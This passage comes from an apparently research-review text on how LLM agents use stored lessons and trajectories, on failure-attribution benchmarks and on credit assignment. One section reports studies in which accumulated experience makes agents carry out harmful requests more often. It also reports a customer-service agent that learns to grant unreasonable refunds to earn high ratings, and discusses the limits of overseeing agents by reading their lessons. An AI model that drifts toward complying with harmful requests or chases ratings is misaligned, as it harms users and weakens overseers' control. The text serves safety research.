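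Many of their test sets are also too small to detect the effect. In the original ExpeL experiments, adding insights to the trajectories gained only 8 points on HotpotQA and 4.5 on ALFWorld, so an agent that followed every insight would lose only about that much if the insights became useless. With 100 tasks, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 5 points by the earlier rough calculation, so the experiment could easily miss even a true loss of 8 points.

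The ReasoningBank test is more precise. Pooling the 584 tasks from its four sites would lower the standard error of a difference to about 2 points, so we should be able to detect a complete loss of the 5 to 8 point gain that Ouyang and colleagues reported for ReasoningBank.

The changes to trajectories are also more severe than the changes to insights. In the example about the Grand Duke's wife, the corrupted version of the first insight replaces only two of its 26 words. A reader can still tell that the advice is to look up the exact name, so an agent that follows it is using the content. The irrelevant insights are harmless remarks about art and literature that don't recommend any action. The irrelevant trajectory, by contrast, shows an agent searching for the wrong people and answering "yes" to a question about a place, so an agent that imitates it will fail.

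Trajectories also show the agent how to write an action. In ExpeL they replace the hand-written examples, so an agent with an empty trajectory section may have no example of the format, while an agent with empty insights still has its trajectories. Some of the gap between trajectories and insights may therefore reflect the need for a worked example of any sort.

A fairer comparison would be to give the agent insights that recommend the wrong action. If the agent ignored those too, that would be much stronger evidence that it disregards its insights.

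### Evidence from agents that followed bad advice

Agents sometimes follow wrong insights. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures from five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent solved three times out of three without memory. An LLM judge compared each failed attempt with a successful one to find where they diverged.

The judge traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the item was wrong. In most of the others, the agent used a valid item in the wrong situation or in the wrong way. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found similar shares for the two other systems they tested, with 49 of 101 failures for ExpeL and 37 of 78 for ReasoningBank.

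One of the wrong items was an ExpeL rule about ALFWorld's lamp tasks, such as the one with the mug and the desk lamp. According to the rule, the task is complete once the object is beside the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed a task it could solve without it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from ReasoningBank. A customer asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent recalled a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and reported a refund of $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the details of a different order and gave the correct amount, $365.42.

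Lee and colleagues selected failures, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often agents follow their lessons overall. Their judge also relied on the agent's stated reasoning, which they acknowledge may not be the real cause of its actions. But the cases rule out the strongest reading of the faithfulness result, that agents never act on a lesson's content.

Lee and colleagues also compared different sets of lessons with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, the agent averaged 56.3% on unfamiliar items without memory, 51.0% with ExpeL's rules, and 73.0% with their own insights, which a model wrote from individual attempts. The gap between the two sets suggests that the presence of a lesson section isn't all that matters. However, the sets differ in length and format as well as content, and the scores behind the 73.0% average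 varied considerably across three trials.

### Facts and notes have clearer effects

The evidence is stronger for memories about the task at hand. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes agents that save notes during a long task and reread them after the system clears their context. The experiment copied each attempt when its context was first cleared and varied only the notes. One copy continued with its own notes, one with blank notes, and one with notes from a different task.

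Blank notes lowered the average success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. Because the copies shared a history up to that point, the difference must come from the notes or from chance afterward. However, these agents had been trained to use their notes, unlike the agents that read ExpeL's insights.

A single wrong fact can greatly affect what an agent does. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents with a correct, corrupted or missing record about the state of their task. Across 150 cases, the corrupted record substantially reduced success and led to unsafe actions, even though all the other records were correct. Deleting the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed.

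Agents can overlook precise information too. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent had the correct value in its prompt in 55 test episodes but failed to act on it in 25 of them. Vagueness therefore can't be the only reason agents ignore what they read.

Agents can have difficulty turning strategic advice into moves. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) compares human players with language agents and finds that some agents can describe a useful strategy but don't use it to restrict their choices. These agents accumulate reflections but repeat the same failures in later games.

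### Can people oversee an agent by reading its lessons?

Reflexion and ExpeL both present written lessons as a way for people to monitor or correct an agent. A list of 20 insights is easier to inspect than billions of weights.

Reading the list of insights may not reveal much about the agent. If an agent performs equally well with symbols in place of its insights, the insights probably don't explain its performance well. An expert can't assume that the agent will follow a sensible new rule, or that deleting a bad one will change its behaviour. ExpeL's results hint at this, since the hand-written rules for HotpotQA seem to have added almost nothing to the trajectories.

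The faithfulness experiments suggest that an overseer should pay at least as much attention to the stored trajectories as to the insights. The trajectories are longer and harder to review, and nobody wrote them as explanations. A person may see a bad action in a trajectory as an incidental detail, but the agent may still copy it.

Lee and colleagues' results make the overseer's job harder, because a wrong rule can do harm even in a system that gains little from its good ones. The overseer can't tell which rules have an effect just by reading them. It is safer to test each important edit by running the agent with and without it on tasks where the rule should matter.

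Knowing where an insight came from also helps. Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links every insight to the trajectory behind it, and the agent can open that trajectory when it doubts the insight. The agent averaged 90.2 over eight sets of tasks with the links and 87.0 with the same insights alone. Failures that the judge attributed to a wrong or inapplicable insight fell from 26 to 13. A person could follow the same links to check an insight, although the trajectory won't always show whether it is right.

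### Harmless lessons and unsafe actions

Lessons that make an agent less safe may contain nothing that even a careful reader would correct. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including several members of the team behind the faithfulness experiments, studied this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. They measured the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out, so a higher figure is worse.

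The first method tested was Agent Workflow Memory. With its workflows in the prompt, all seven models behaved unsafely more often on all three safety benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests to web agents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

ReasoningBank's written lessons had a similar effect. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues checked whether a longer prompt was responsible by replacing the lessons with extra general instructions of about the same length. The figures are percentages for BrowserART.

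| Model | No experience | With lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

With only 100 requests, a difference for a single model, such as Claude's, could be due to chance. But the rate rose for all five models both here and on a household benchmark, so the overall increase is probably real.

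In one household example, the harmful request was to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The agent's prompt contained three lessons: concentrate on objects that matter to the task, locate an object before using it, and don't worry about a few unnecessary steps. A reviewer would see no obvious reason to delete any of them. Yet retrieving more such lessons made the agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the lessons cover how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, so together they push the agent towards acting.

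Human annotators examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Part of the increase therefore came from agents completing requests they would previously have failed at, rather than from a greater willingness to cause harm.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the content of the lessons causes the loss of safety. This is hard to reconcile with the faithfulness result for ReasoningBank, in which the content hardly mattered. But the safety experiment's control replaced the memory section with longer instructions, while the faithfulness experiment kept the section and replaced the lessons in it with symbols. The safety experiment therefore rules out length as the cause, but not the presence of a memory section. The added instructions also included clarifications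 and constraints, which could have made the agent more careful. Replacing the lessons with symbols in the safety experiment would better test whether their content is the cause.

Both results could also be correct. Carrying out or refusing a request is a broad choice, and a few sentences about getting things done may be enough to change it. Finding the right button on a web page requires more specific help, which those sentences don't provide.

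In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found an even larger loss of safety in a coding agent. The agent, which ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. Without these strategies in its prompt, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The study compared the agent with and without its strategies, so the figures don't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of simply having strategies in the prompt.

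They also tested memories made up of past actions and the feedback on them. In one simulation, a customer-service agent granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated abruptly, so checking its memory at round 50 would have missed the problem.

Attempts to correct such memories have partly succeeded. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues instead let the memory include examples of the agent refusing harmful tasks. This largely prevented the increase in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it began refusing some of them.

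## Can a model tell which step made an attempt fail?

Lee and colleagues point out that wrong lessons often start with a wrong guess about which actions caused the outcome. Reflexion and ExpeL leave credit assignment, the problem of identifying those actions, to a language model whose only feedback is often whether the attempt succeeded.

### Ten steps and one result

Suppose an agent in the simulated kitchen has to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. It takes ten steps:

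1. Go to the shelf, which is empty.
2. Go to the countertop, which has a cup and a mug on it.
3. Take the cup.
4. Go to the fridge.
5. Open the fridge.
6. Cool the cup.
7. Close the fridge.
8. Go to the coffee machine.
9. Put the cup in the coffee machine.
10. Declare the task finished.

The environment then reports a failure. The agent's mistake was taking the cup at step 3, but every later command worked, so nothing seemed wrong until the end. If a model traces the failure to step 9, it might write "Check the coffee machine before you put anything in it", which doesn't help. Tracing it to step 3 might instead produce "Before you take an object, check that it is the one the task names", which could have changed the agent's choice.

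To make this exact, let V(hₜ) be the probability that the agent completes the task from history hₜ if it carries on in its usual way. The credit for step t is the change in that probability:

cₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

If the agent had an 80% chance of success before it took the cup and a 10% chance afterwards, step 3 has a credit of −0.7. Over the whole attempt, the credits add up to

c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀ = R − V(h₁)

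where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If V(h₁) is 0.8, a failure means that the ten credits add up to −0.8. It doesn't show how to divide that total among the steps.

A researcher could estimate each V by rerunning the agent from that point. Each estimate needs roughly 100 runs for a standard error of 5 percentage points, so ten starting points would take about 1,000 runs. Few systems can do that many for every failed attempt.

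### What a successful attempt adds

A contrastive pair, meaning a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, helps narrow down which step caused the failure. If the agent's second attempt succeeds and differs only in taking the mug at step 3, the mistake was at step 3. Real pairs usually differ in more than one choice. On its second attempt, the agent might search a cabinet first, find a different mug there, and wash it before cooling it. If two attempts differ in five choices, any of 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations of those choices could explain the different results.

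Once the two attempts diverge, their later steps are also hard to compare one by one, because the agent is no longer in the same situation in both. AutoGuide, a 2024 method that writes lessons for particular situations, looks at the first point of divergence. But that first difference may be harmless, such as opening a different cabinet.

A failed attempt can consist mostly of good steps. In *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents*, Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that finds and fetches an egg correctly but then fails to boil it. They add that successful attempts can contain poor actions that happen to cancel out. A model that reads only the final results may advise against fetching the egg that way, or recommend a pointless detour from an attempt that succeeded.

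Sometimes the difference between failure and success is just luck. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, returned each to a randomly chosen step, and let the agent repeat its own action and continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although nobody had corrected anything. A model that has to explain why the original run failed and the replay succeeded will probably still give a reason.

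### How often models find the decisive error

Several benchmarks test whether a model can find the mistake in the log of a failed run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would make the run succeed. The word "earliest" matters because an agent can often recover from a mistake later. In the kitchen example, the agent could still have swapped the cup for the mug at step 8.

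Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has 184 failed runs from systems in which several LLM agents work together. Experts marked the decisive step in each. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that initial accuracy at identifying this step was 25.5% on runs from algorithm-generated systems and 8.8% on runs from hand-crafted ones. *AgenTracer* (2026) then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on failures whose decisive steps were known from replaying runs or planting errors. It outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

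In August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* reported 55.2% and 29.3% on the two parts of the benchmark. Accuracy has roughly doubled on one part and tripled on the other, though the later results used newer models as well as better methods.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 longer failures, averaging 156 steps. The next table shows the percentage of failures in which a model named exactly the right step. With the step-by-step prompt, the model reads the log in order and looks for the error as it goes. The last column gives the result of each paper's own method.

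| Logs | Model | Step-by-step prompt | Specialised method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Claude Opus 5 | 42.4 | 55.2 |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Claude Opus 5 | 25.9 | 29.3 |
| Who&When, all | GLM-5.2 | 27.2 | 52.7 |
| LongRCA Bench, 200 logs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0 | 30.0 |

The hand-crafted part of Who&When has only 58 logs, so the specialised method found the right step in just two more of them.

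The third row shows DeFA, which traces how information passes between steps. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of top films at step 12. Another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16 but left out *Demon Slayer*, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA followed the table through these steps and identified step 16 as the source of the error. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

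Many of the wrong answers were only one step off. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it named the exact step 17.9% of the time and came within one step 46.7% of the time. The figures for DeFA were 52.7% and 57.1%, so much of its advantage came from choosing correctly between neighbouring steps. An answer that is one step off may still be enough for a general lesson. DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% on logs of 33 to 130 steps.

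A mistake is hard to find in a long log because other work can obscure it. In LongRCA Bench, a median of 48 steps follow the decisive error. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different error in the budget but not this one.

People also find it difficult to identify the step that made an attempt fail. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA log, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts settled these disagreements, but a model that disagrees with the final label isn't necessarily wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses a benchmark that accepts more than one perspective on the same failure.

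### High scores that need little diagnosis

Accuracy is much higher on some newer tests. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by replaying a successful run up to some point and then planting an error, so the error's location is known. With the same step-by-step prompt, GLM-5.2 found the right step in 69.0% of a sample of these runs, compared with 27.2% on Who&When. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because accuracy on them is "nearly saturated".

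However, a planted error can be easy to recognise from its wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without seeing the task or any other step. It found the error in all 311 runs from a household agent and in 95.2% of the runs from a second system. In one household run, the agent treated a CD as a cellphone. The classifier picked out that step even though it could not know the task called for a cellphone.

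On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of errors that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. Results on planted errors therefore poorly predict how well a model will diagnose an agent's own mistakes.

A model can also guess the failed step from its position. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests, because many agents fail by giving up and the benchmark then marks the point where they stopped. In only 66 of 596 failures by customer-service agents did replay confirm a decisive step, meaning an action that had put the goal out of reach. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance. An agent that gives up too early may not have made any earlier mistake, and a useful lesson has to specify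 what it should have done next.

### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

Canale and Soulis avoid labels altogether. A model reads a failed run, names one step, and proposes a replacement action. The system restores the environment to the moment before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times with the replacement a′ and five times with the original action aₜ. The score is

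success rate with a′ − success rate with aₜ

The second term removes successes that the agent would have had anyway.

The 62 runs averaged 66 steps, and each model was told that a run had failed but not why. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. The differences among the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Five runs had a failing step that no model identified.

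In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once when it repeated its original action. Two other models told the agent to look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three, so more than one step could repair the run. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times with the original refund. A diagnosis that is off by one step can therefore do harm when it leads to a specific action.

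These results are more encouraging than the accuracies on long logs because any correction that works counts as a success. But each correction applies to only one run, so the experiment is closer to writing a reflection for Reflexion than to writing an insight for new tasks.

Deng and colleagues tested whether a better diagnosis also leads to better lessons for new tasks. They used Trace2Skill, a system that turns past attempts into written instructions, and replaced its analysis of failures with DeFA's. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, the success rate rose by 6 to 15 points in all four settings. A 6-point gain alone could be due to chance, but gains in every setting are stronger evidence. Since DeFA replaced the whole analysis, some of the improvement may come from its explanations rather than from finding the right step. However, explanations don't always help. ExpeL's insights got worse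 when GPT-4 also read the agent's reflections on its failures.

### Asking for the critical step

A simple remedy is to have the model pick one critical step instead of criticising the whole attempt. *SE-Agent* (2025), a method for coding agents, builds on this idea by combining reflection with changes at critical steps. It generates several attempts at the same software problem, and the model reflects on the strengths and weaknesses of each and writes a revised version. The system also combines good parts of different attempts, removes redundant steps, and selects the best result.

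On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, SE-Agent raised the success rate of an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet from 66.6% to 80.0%. The gain is too large to be noise, but the method also benefits from making several attempts and choosing among them, so this comparison doesn't show how much the focus on critical steps contributes.

Asking a model for one decisive step makes its diagnosis more specific, but the attribution benchmarks suggest that this isn't enough to make the diagnosis correct. Their plain prompts already include this request, and GPT-5.6 Sol still named the right step only 17% of the time on the 200 LongRCA logs when it read the whole log at once.

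### Comparing segments instead of whole attempts

Forouzandeh and colleagues divide each trajectory into smaller parts, so that one bad part doesn't discredit the rest. Their system, MACLA, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the trajectory into segments that each serve a subgoal, such as fetching an egg.
2. It turns each segment into a procedure with a goal, the conditions for starting, a sequence of actions, and the result to expect.
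3. The system merges similar procedures and counts how often each one succeeds and fails.
4. Once a procedure has enough of both, the model compares the successful and failed uses. It can then add a starting condition, repair the order of the actions, or correct the expected result.

The steps that fetched the egg can still serve as a useful procedure even though the boiling failed. The comparison is also narrower than in ExpeL, because it covers one subgoal at a time.

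To choose a procedure, MACLA estimates each one's reliability as α/(α + β), where α counts successes and β counts failures. Eight successes and two failures give an estimate of 0.8. The choice also depends on how well the procedure fits the current observation and whether it has failed in similar situations. MACLA adds a bonus for procedures whose reliability is still uncertain, so that it keeps trying them. If no procedure scores high enough, the model chooses an action without one.

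MACLA condensed 2,851 trajectories into 187 procedures and succeeded on 90.3% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. This result covers the whole system, including how it selects procedures, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing segments.

DeFA provides more direct evidence that splitting a log helps a model find errors. It shows the model one segment in full and summaries of the others. Without this division, its accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%, or 15 fewer logs correct. But DeFA uses its segments only to make a long log easier to read, and doesn't compare them with successful attempts.

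### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

WikiTrace, the system by Lee and colleagues, links each insight to the full trajectory and to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, so the agent can check these sources in case the diagnosis is wrong. The agent is prompted to open them when an action fails, or when an insight is too vague, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed attempt.

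In one Minecraft task, an insight from a failed attempt ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. The agent opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same insights but no links to the attempts followed the wrong insight and failed.

Across three text-based environments, the agent changed its plan in 43% of the runs in which it opened a source. The links helped most when the agent got stuck and looked for a specific fact, and in those runs it scored 17.3 points higher than the agent without links. However, the agent chose when to look, so these runs may differ from the others in other ways.

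The links also make it safer to learn from failures. On the Minecraft tasks and ScienceWorld, insights from failed attempts led to higher scores than insights from successful ones, but they also caused the agent to fail some of the tasks it usually solved without memory. Links reduced this share from 9.3% to 7.1% on the Minecraft tasks, but only from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link doesn't verify an insight. In the kitchen example, an agent that doubted the advice about the coffee machine could open the old trajectory, which would show that the task asked for a mug and the agent had taken a cup. But it would still have to notice the mismatch, which the writer of the lesson had missed.

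## Why does a general lesson leave the next action open?

A lesson can be true and based on a correct diagnosis but still not help an agent decide what to do next. "Before you take an object, check that it is the one the task names" would have been good advice for the agent that took a cup instead of a mug, but it doesn't help an agent facing six closed cabinets choose which one to open.

### The argument

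ExpeL is the clearest case, because Zhao and colleagues fix the list of insights before the first step and then put it unchanged into every prompt. The argument runs as follows:

1. The insights are the same text at every step of a task.
2. The right action changes from step to step. An agent holding a dirty knife at a countertop should go to the sink, and once there it should clean the knife.
3. The insights therefore can't pick out the action by themselves. Something has to connect them to the current situation.
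4. That work falls to the model. At each step it must decide whether an insight applies and, if so, which of the available commands would carry it out.

An agent given a general lesson may still choose well, since a capable model may be very good at working out the next action from it. Experiments are needed to measure how often models fail to do this.

Like an insight, a stored trajectory doesn't change during the task, but it can still guide the next action because it pairs each observation with the action that followed. The model can look for the observation most like its own and copy the action. ExpeL prompts for rules that apply everywhere, so its insights mostly lack such pairs.

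A formal test of whether information settles a choice comes from Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They apply it to facts about the agent's situation, but it works for lessons too. Let S be a set of situations in which the agent has the same information, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The information can determine the action only if

⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

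For an insight to determine the next action, at least one action must be correct in every situation where the agent reads it. For example, an agent reads "Go to the right appliance before you use it" at the countertop, where the correct action is to go to the sink, and again at the sink, where the correct action is to clean the knife. No action is correct in both places, so the insight alone can't determine what to do.

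### How far does a lesson narrow the choice?

In an invented example, an agent is looking for a mug and has already searched cabinet 1. It can go back to cabinet 1, or go to cabinet 2, drawer 1, shelf 1 or the coffee machine. Without a lesson, the model gives these five actions equal probability.

The information in a lesson can be written as

log₂(1/q)

where q is the total probability that the model had given to the actions the lesson allows. One bit corresponds to halving the options.

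| Lesson | Actions left | q | Information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Search systematically." | 4 | 0.8 | 0.32 bits |
| "If you need a mug, try the coffee machine first." | 1 | 0.2 | 2.32 bits |

"Search systematically" rules out only returning to cabinet 1. If the mug is at the coffee machine, the agent's chance of going there next rises from 20% to 25%. The rule about mugs raises that chance to 100% if the agent follows it.

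These figures measure how much a lesson narrows the choice, not whether the lesson is right. If the mug is in drawer 1, the rule about mugs still provides 2.32 bits but steers the agent away from the mug, while "search systematically" keeps drawer 1 as an option.

The general lesson can also make up for providing less information per step by applying at more steps. If it rules out one of five options at each of eight steps, it provides about 2.6 bits in total, slightly more than the rule about mugs provides at its one step. But to benefit, the model has to keep track of where it has already looked, which is difficult for some of the models that Li and colleagues tested. One of these is JEV, which picks from a list of actions without writing out any reasoning. In ALFWorld situations where the agent still had to find an object, JEV's accuracy fell from 72% to 48% once the history was longer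 than seven steps, while Gemma-4-31B's stayed between 72% and 82%.

A lesson adds little when the model would have chosen correctly anyway. If the model already gives the coffee machine a probability of 90%, the rule about mugs provides only 0.15 bits.

### Why did the advice about the pan work?

One of ExpeL's successes seems to contradict the argument. Its agent went straight to the stove burners and found a pan that the ReAct agent had failed to find. Zhao and colleagues credit an insight that advises the agent, when searching for an item, to "consider its nature and its typical usage". This advice is very general, yet the agent's first action was a good one.

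The likely explanation is that the model could fill in what the advice left out. It was trained on a lot of text about kitchens, including what people do with pans and where. The insight prompted it to use that information, which ruled out most of the other places. The ReAct agent ran on the same model and presumably had the same information, but it may have lacked a prompt to use it.

However, the same insight also names stove burners and countertops as the likely places for a pan. An agent looking for a pan had almost nothing left to work out, so this is a weaker case for general advice than it appears. A better test would use objects that the insight doesn't mention. If the advice works by drawing on the model's knowledge, it should help the agent find a bar of soap, which has a usual place, but not a set of keys, which could be anywhere.

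Zhao and colleagues noticed two other changes that may have come from broad insights. One was in HotpotQA, where the agent began to finish difficult questions by giving its most probable answer instead of "Unknown". One of its insights was that the answer might be in observations it had already made. At the last step the agent can do little except answer or give up, so even broad advice can determine which it does.

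In ALFWorld, an agent that had picked up the wrong object put it back and resumed its search. The insight to reassess the situation when an attempt makes no progress may have encouraged this. That advice allowed many different actions, and the model had to find the useful one itself. All three cases come from trajectories that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

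### Failures that appeared with the lessons

On a website, the model's general knowledge is less help, because it doesn't reveal which button a particular shop uses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in the faithfulness study, looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. They sorted most of these failures into three groups:

- **Distraction:** the agent pursues something the lessons suggest instead of what the user asked for.
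- **Overreliance:** the agent follows the lessons' assumptions about a page or procedure although the current page is different.
- **Premature inference:** the agent concludes from the lessons what must be true and skips a check or stops early.

The figures are percentages of the failures for each model and site.

| Site | Model | Distraction | Overreliance | Premature inference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
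| Shopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Shopping | Qwen3-32B | 79.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Shopping | Qwen3-14B | 74.3 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Store management | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Store management | Qwen3-32B | 75.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Store management | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Forum | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Forum | Qwen3-32B | 61.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
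| Forum | Qwen3-14B | 60.9 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Map | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Map | Qwen3-32B | 74.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Map | Qwen3-14B | 72.7 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

Distraction accounts for most of the Qwen models' failures on every site. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that general advice distracts smaller models from the task more easily. Gemini's failures are spread more evenly across types, and on the map site half of them are premature inferences.

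Their example of overreliance shows how sensible advice can go wrong. A user asked for the names and price range of Anker chargers. One lesson recommended searching with precise keywords, and another explained what to do when a search finds nothing suitable. In the printed record, the agent typed "Anker chargers" into the search box but didn't press Enter. It saw a page of unrelated products, decided that the lesson about unsuccessful searches applied, and told the user that there were no Anker chargers in the results. Without the lessons, the agent typed the same words, pressed Enter, and listed chargers costing from $8.99 to $59.99.

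Neither lesson was false, but the advice about keywords didn't cover how to submit the search, and the advice about unsuccessful searches was meant for a search that had taken place. The agent had to notice both things itself.

In the premature inference case, a user asked for the most recent order that was still being processed. With the lessons, the agent reported the newest order even though it had seen that the order was cancelled. Without them, it skipped the cancelled order and reported the next one, which was pending.

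We can't tell from the table how often lessons cause such failures. Agents solve somewhat different tasks each time they run, so some of these tasks would have failed on a second attempt without any lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also selected only the tasks that went wrong, leaving out those that the lessons helped agents solve. The groups are small too. Gemini's percentages for the map site are consistent with 16 failures, in which case the 50% represents eight tasks.

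### How strongly do insights influence the output?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the ExpeL prompt influenced the model's output. They divided the prompt into the system instructions, the insights, the stored trajectories and the agent's current trajectory. They then scored each part with integrated gradients, a method that uses the sensitivity of the model's output to small changes in how it processes a token. A part's score is the average over its tokens.

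On ALFWorld, the insights scored low throughout Qwen3-32B's layers, the successive stages in which the model processes its prompt. Stored trajectories scored moderately, and the current trajectory scored highest, especially in the later layers, where the model forms its output. Four smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Zhao, Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards the most immediate context and so make little use of the insights.

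This fits the finding that replacing insights with nonsense hardly changes success rates, but the method has several weaknesses. The scores cover only the prompt just before the agent's final action. By then the current trajectory contains most of what the agent needs, such as what it is holding and where it is, so a good agent should rely on it heavily. If an insight had sent the agent to the stove burners at the first step, its effect would already be part of the trajectory, and the insight would no longer need to influence the output directly.

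Averaging over tokens can also hide an influential insight. If one of 20 insights matters at a given step, the other 19 lower the average. The full calculation also needed too much memory, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues used the size of the gradient at each token, a simpler measure that earlier work had found to correlate with the full calculation's result.

The scores seem to reflect more than content. When the researchers deleted the insights but kept the line that introduces them, the score of that part rose in the early and middle layers. The analysis therefore supports the claim that insights have little direct influence on the last action, at least in Qwen3 models, but not the stronger claim that the models wrongly ignore them.

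### Tasks that need no lesson

Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose, as a third cause, that a lesson can add little to some tasks. Many of the environments where changing the experience had the least effect consist of factual questions, including HotpotQA and the fact-checking set FEVER. A model that already knows the answer, or how to look it up, has little need of a lesson, like the agent that gives the coffee machine a 90% chance before reading any advice.

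How much a model already knows depends on the model as well as the task. On HotpotQA, insights helped GPT-3.5-turbo in the original ExpeL experiments, but altering them made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the faithfulness study. The two studies used different comparisons, but their results fit the idea that a stronger model needs the advice less.

### When an easier step gets in the way

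An agent can have all the knowledge it needs and still choose the wrong action. Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) with six models that choose from a list of actions. Three, including JEV, are decision models built for this kind of choice. The other three are general language models with reasoning mode switched off.

All six had trouble in ALFWorld when one part of a task had to come before another. JEV completed 70.8% of tasks that required putting two objects away in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it down. In many failures, the agent skipped that first step and just put the object down.

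To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent was at the destination with, for example, a mug it still had to heat. They asked each model twice for its next action, with the same history and available actions. One version gave the full goal, "put a heated mug on the side table", and the other gave only "heat a mug".

With the full goal, JEV assigned 63.8% probability to putting the mug down and 14.6% to actions that led towards heating it. With the shorter goal, the probability of those heating actions rose to 77.6%. The other five models shifted in the same direction. The models could find the required step when it was the only goal, but with the full goal they shifted towards the easier step.

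Liu and colleagues then kept the full goal and added a reminder to the question at every step: "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements". This closely resembles an ExpeL insight, and it is true and relevant in all 116 situations. Adding the reminder changed the models' success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. With so few situations, we can't distinguish changes of this size from chance.

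A reminder followed by an example worked better for some models. The example described a task to put a heated mug on a table and explained that the agent must heat the mug before placing it. The figures are success rates in per cent. The two Qwen rows are for the same model, with different ways of reading out its choice.

| Model | No reminder | Reminder and example |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B, constrained | 41.7 | 58.3 |
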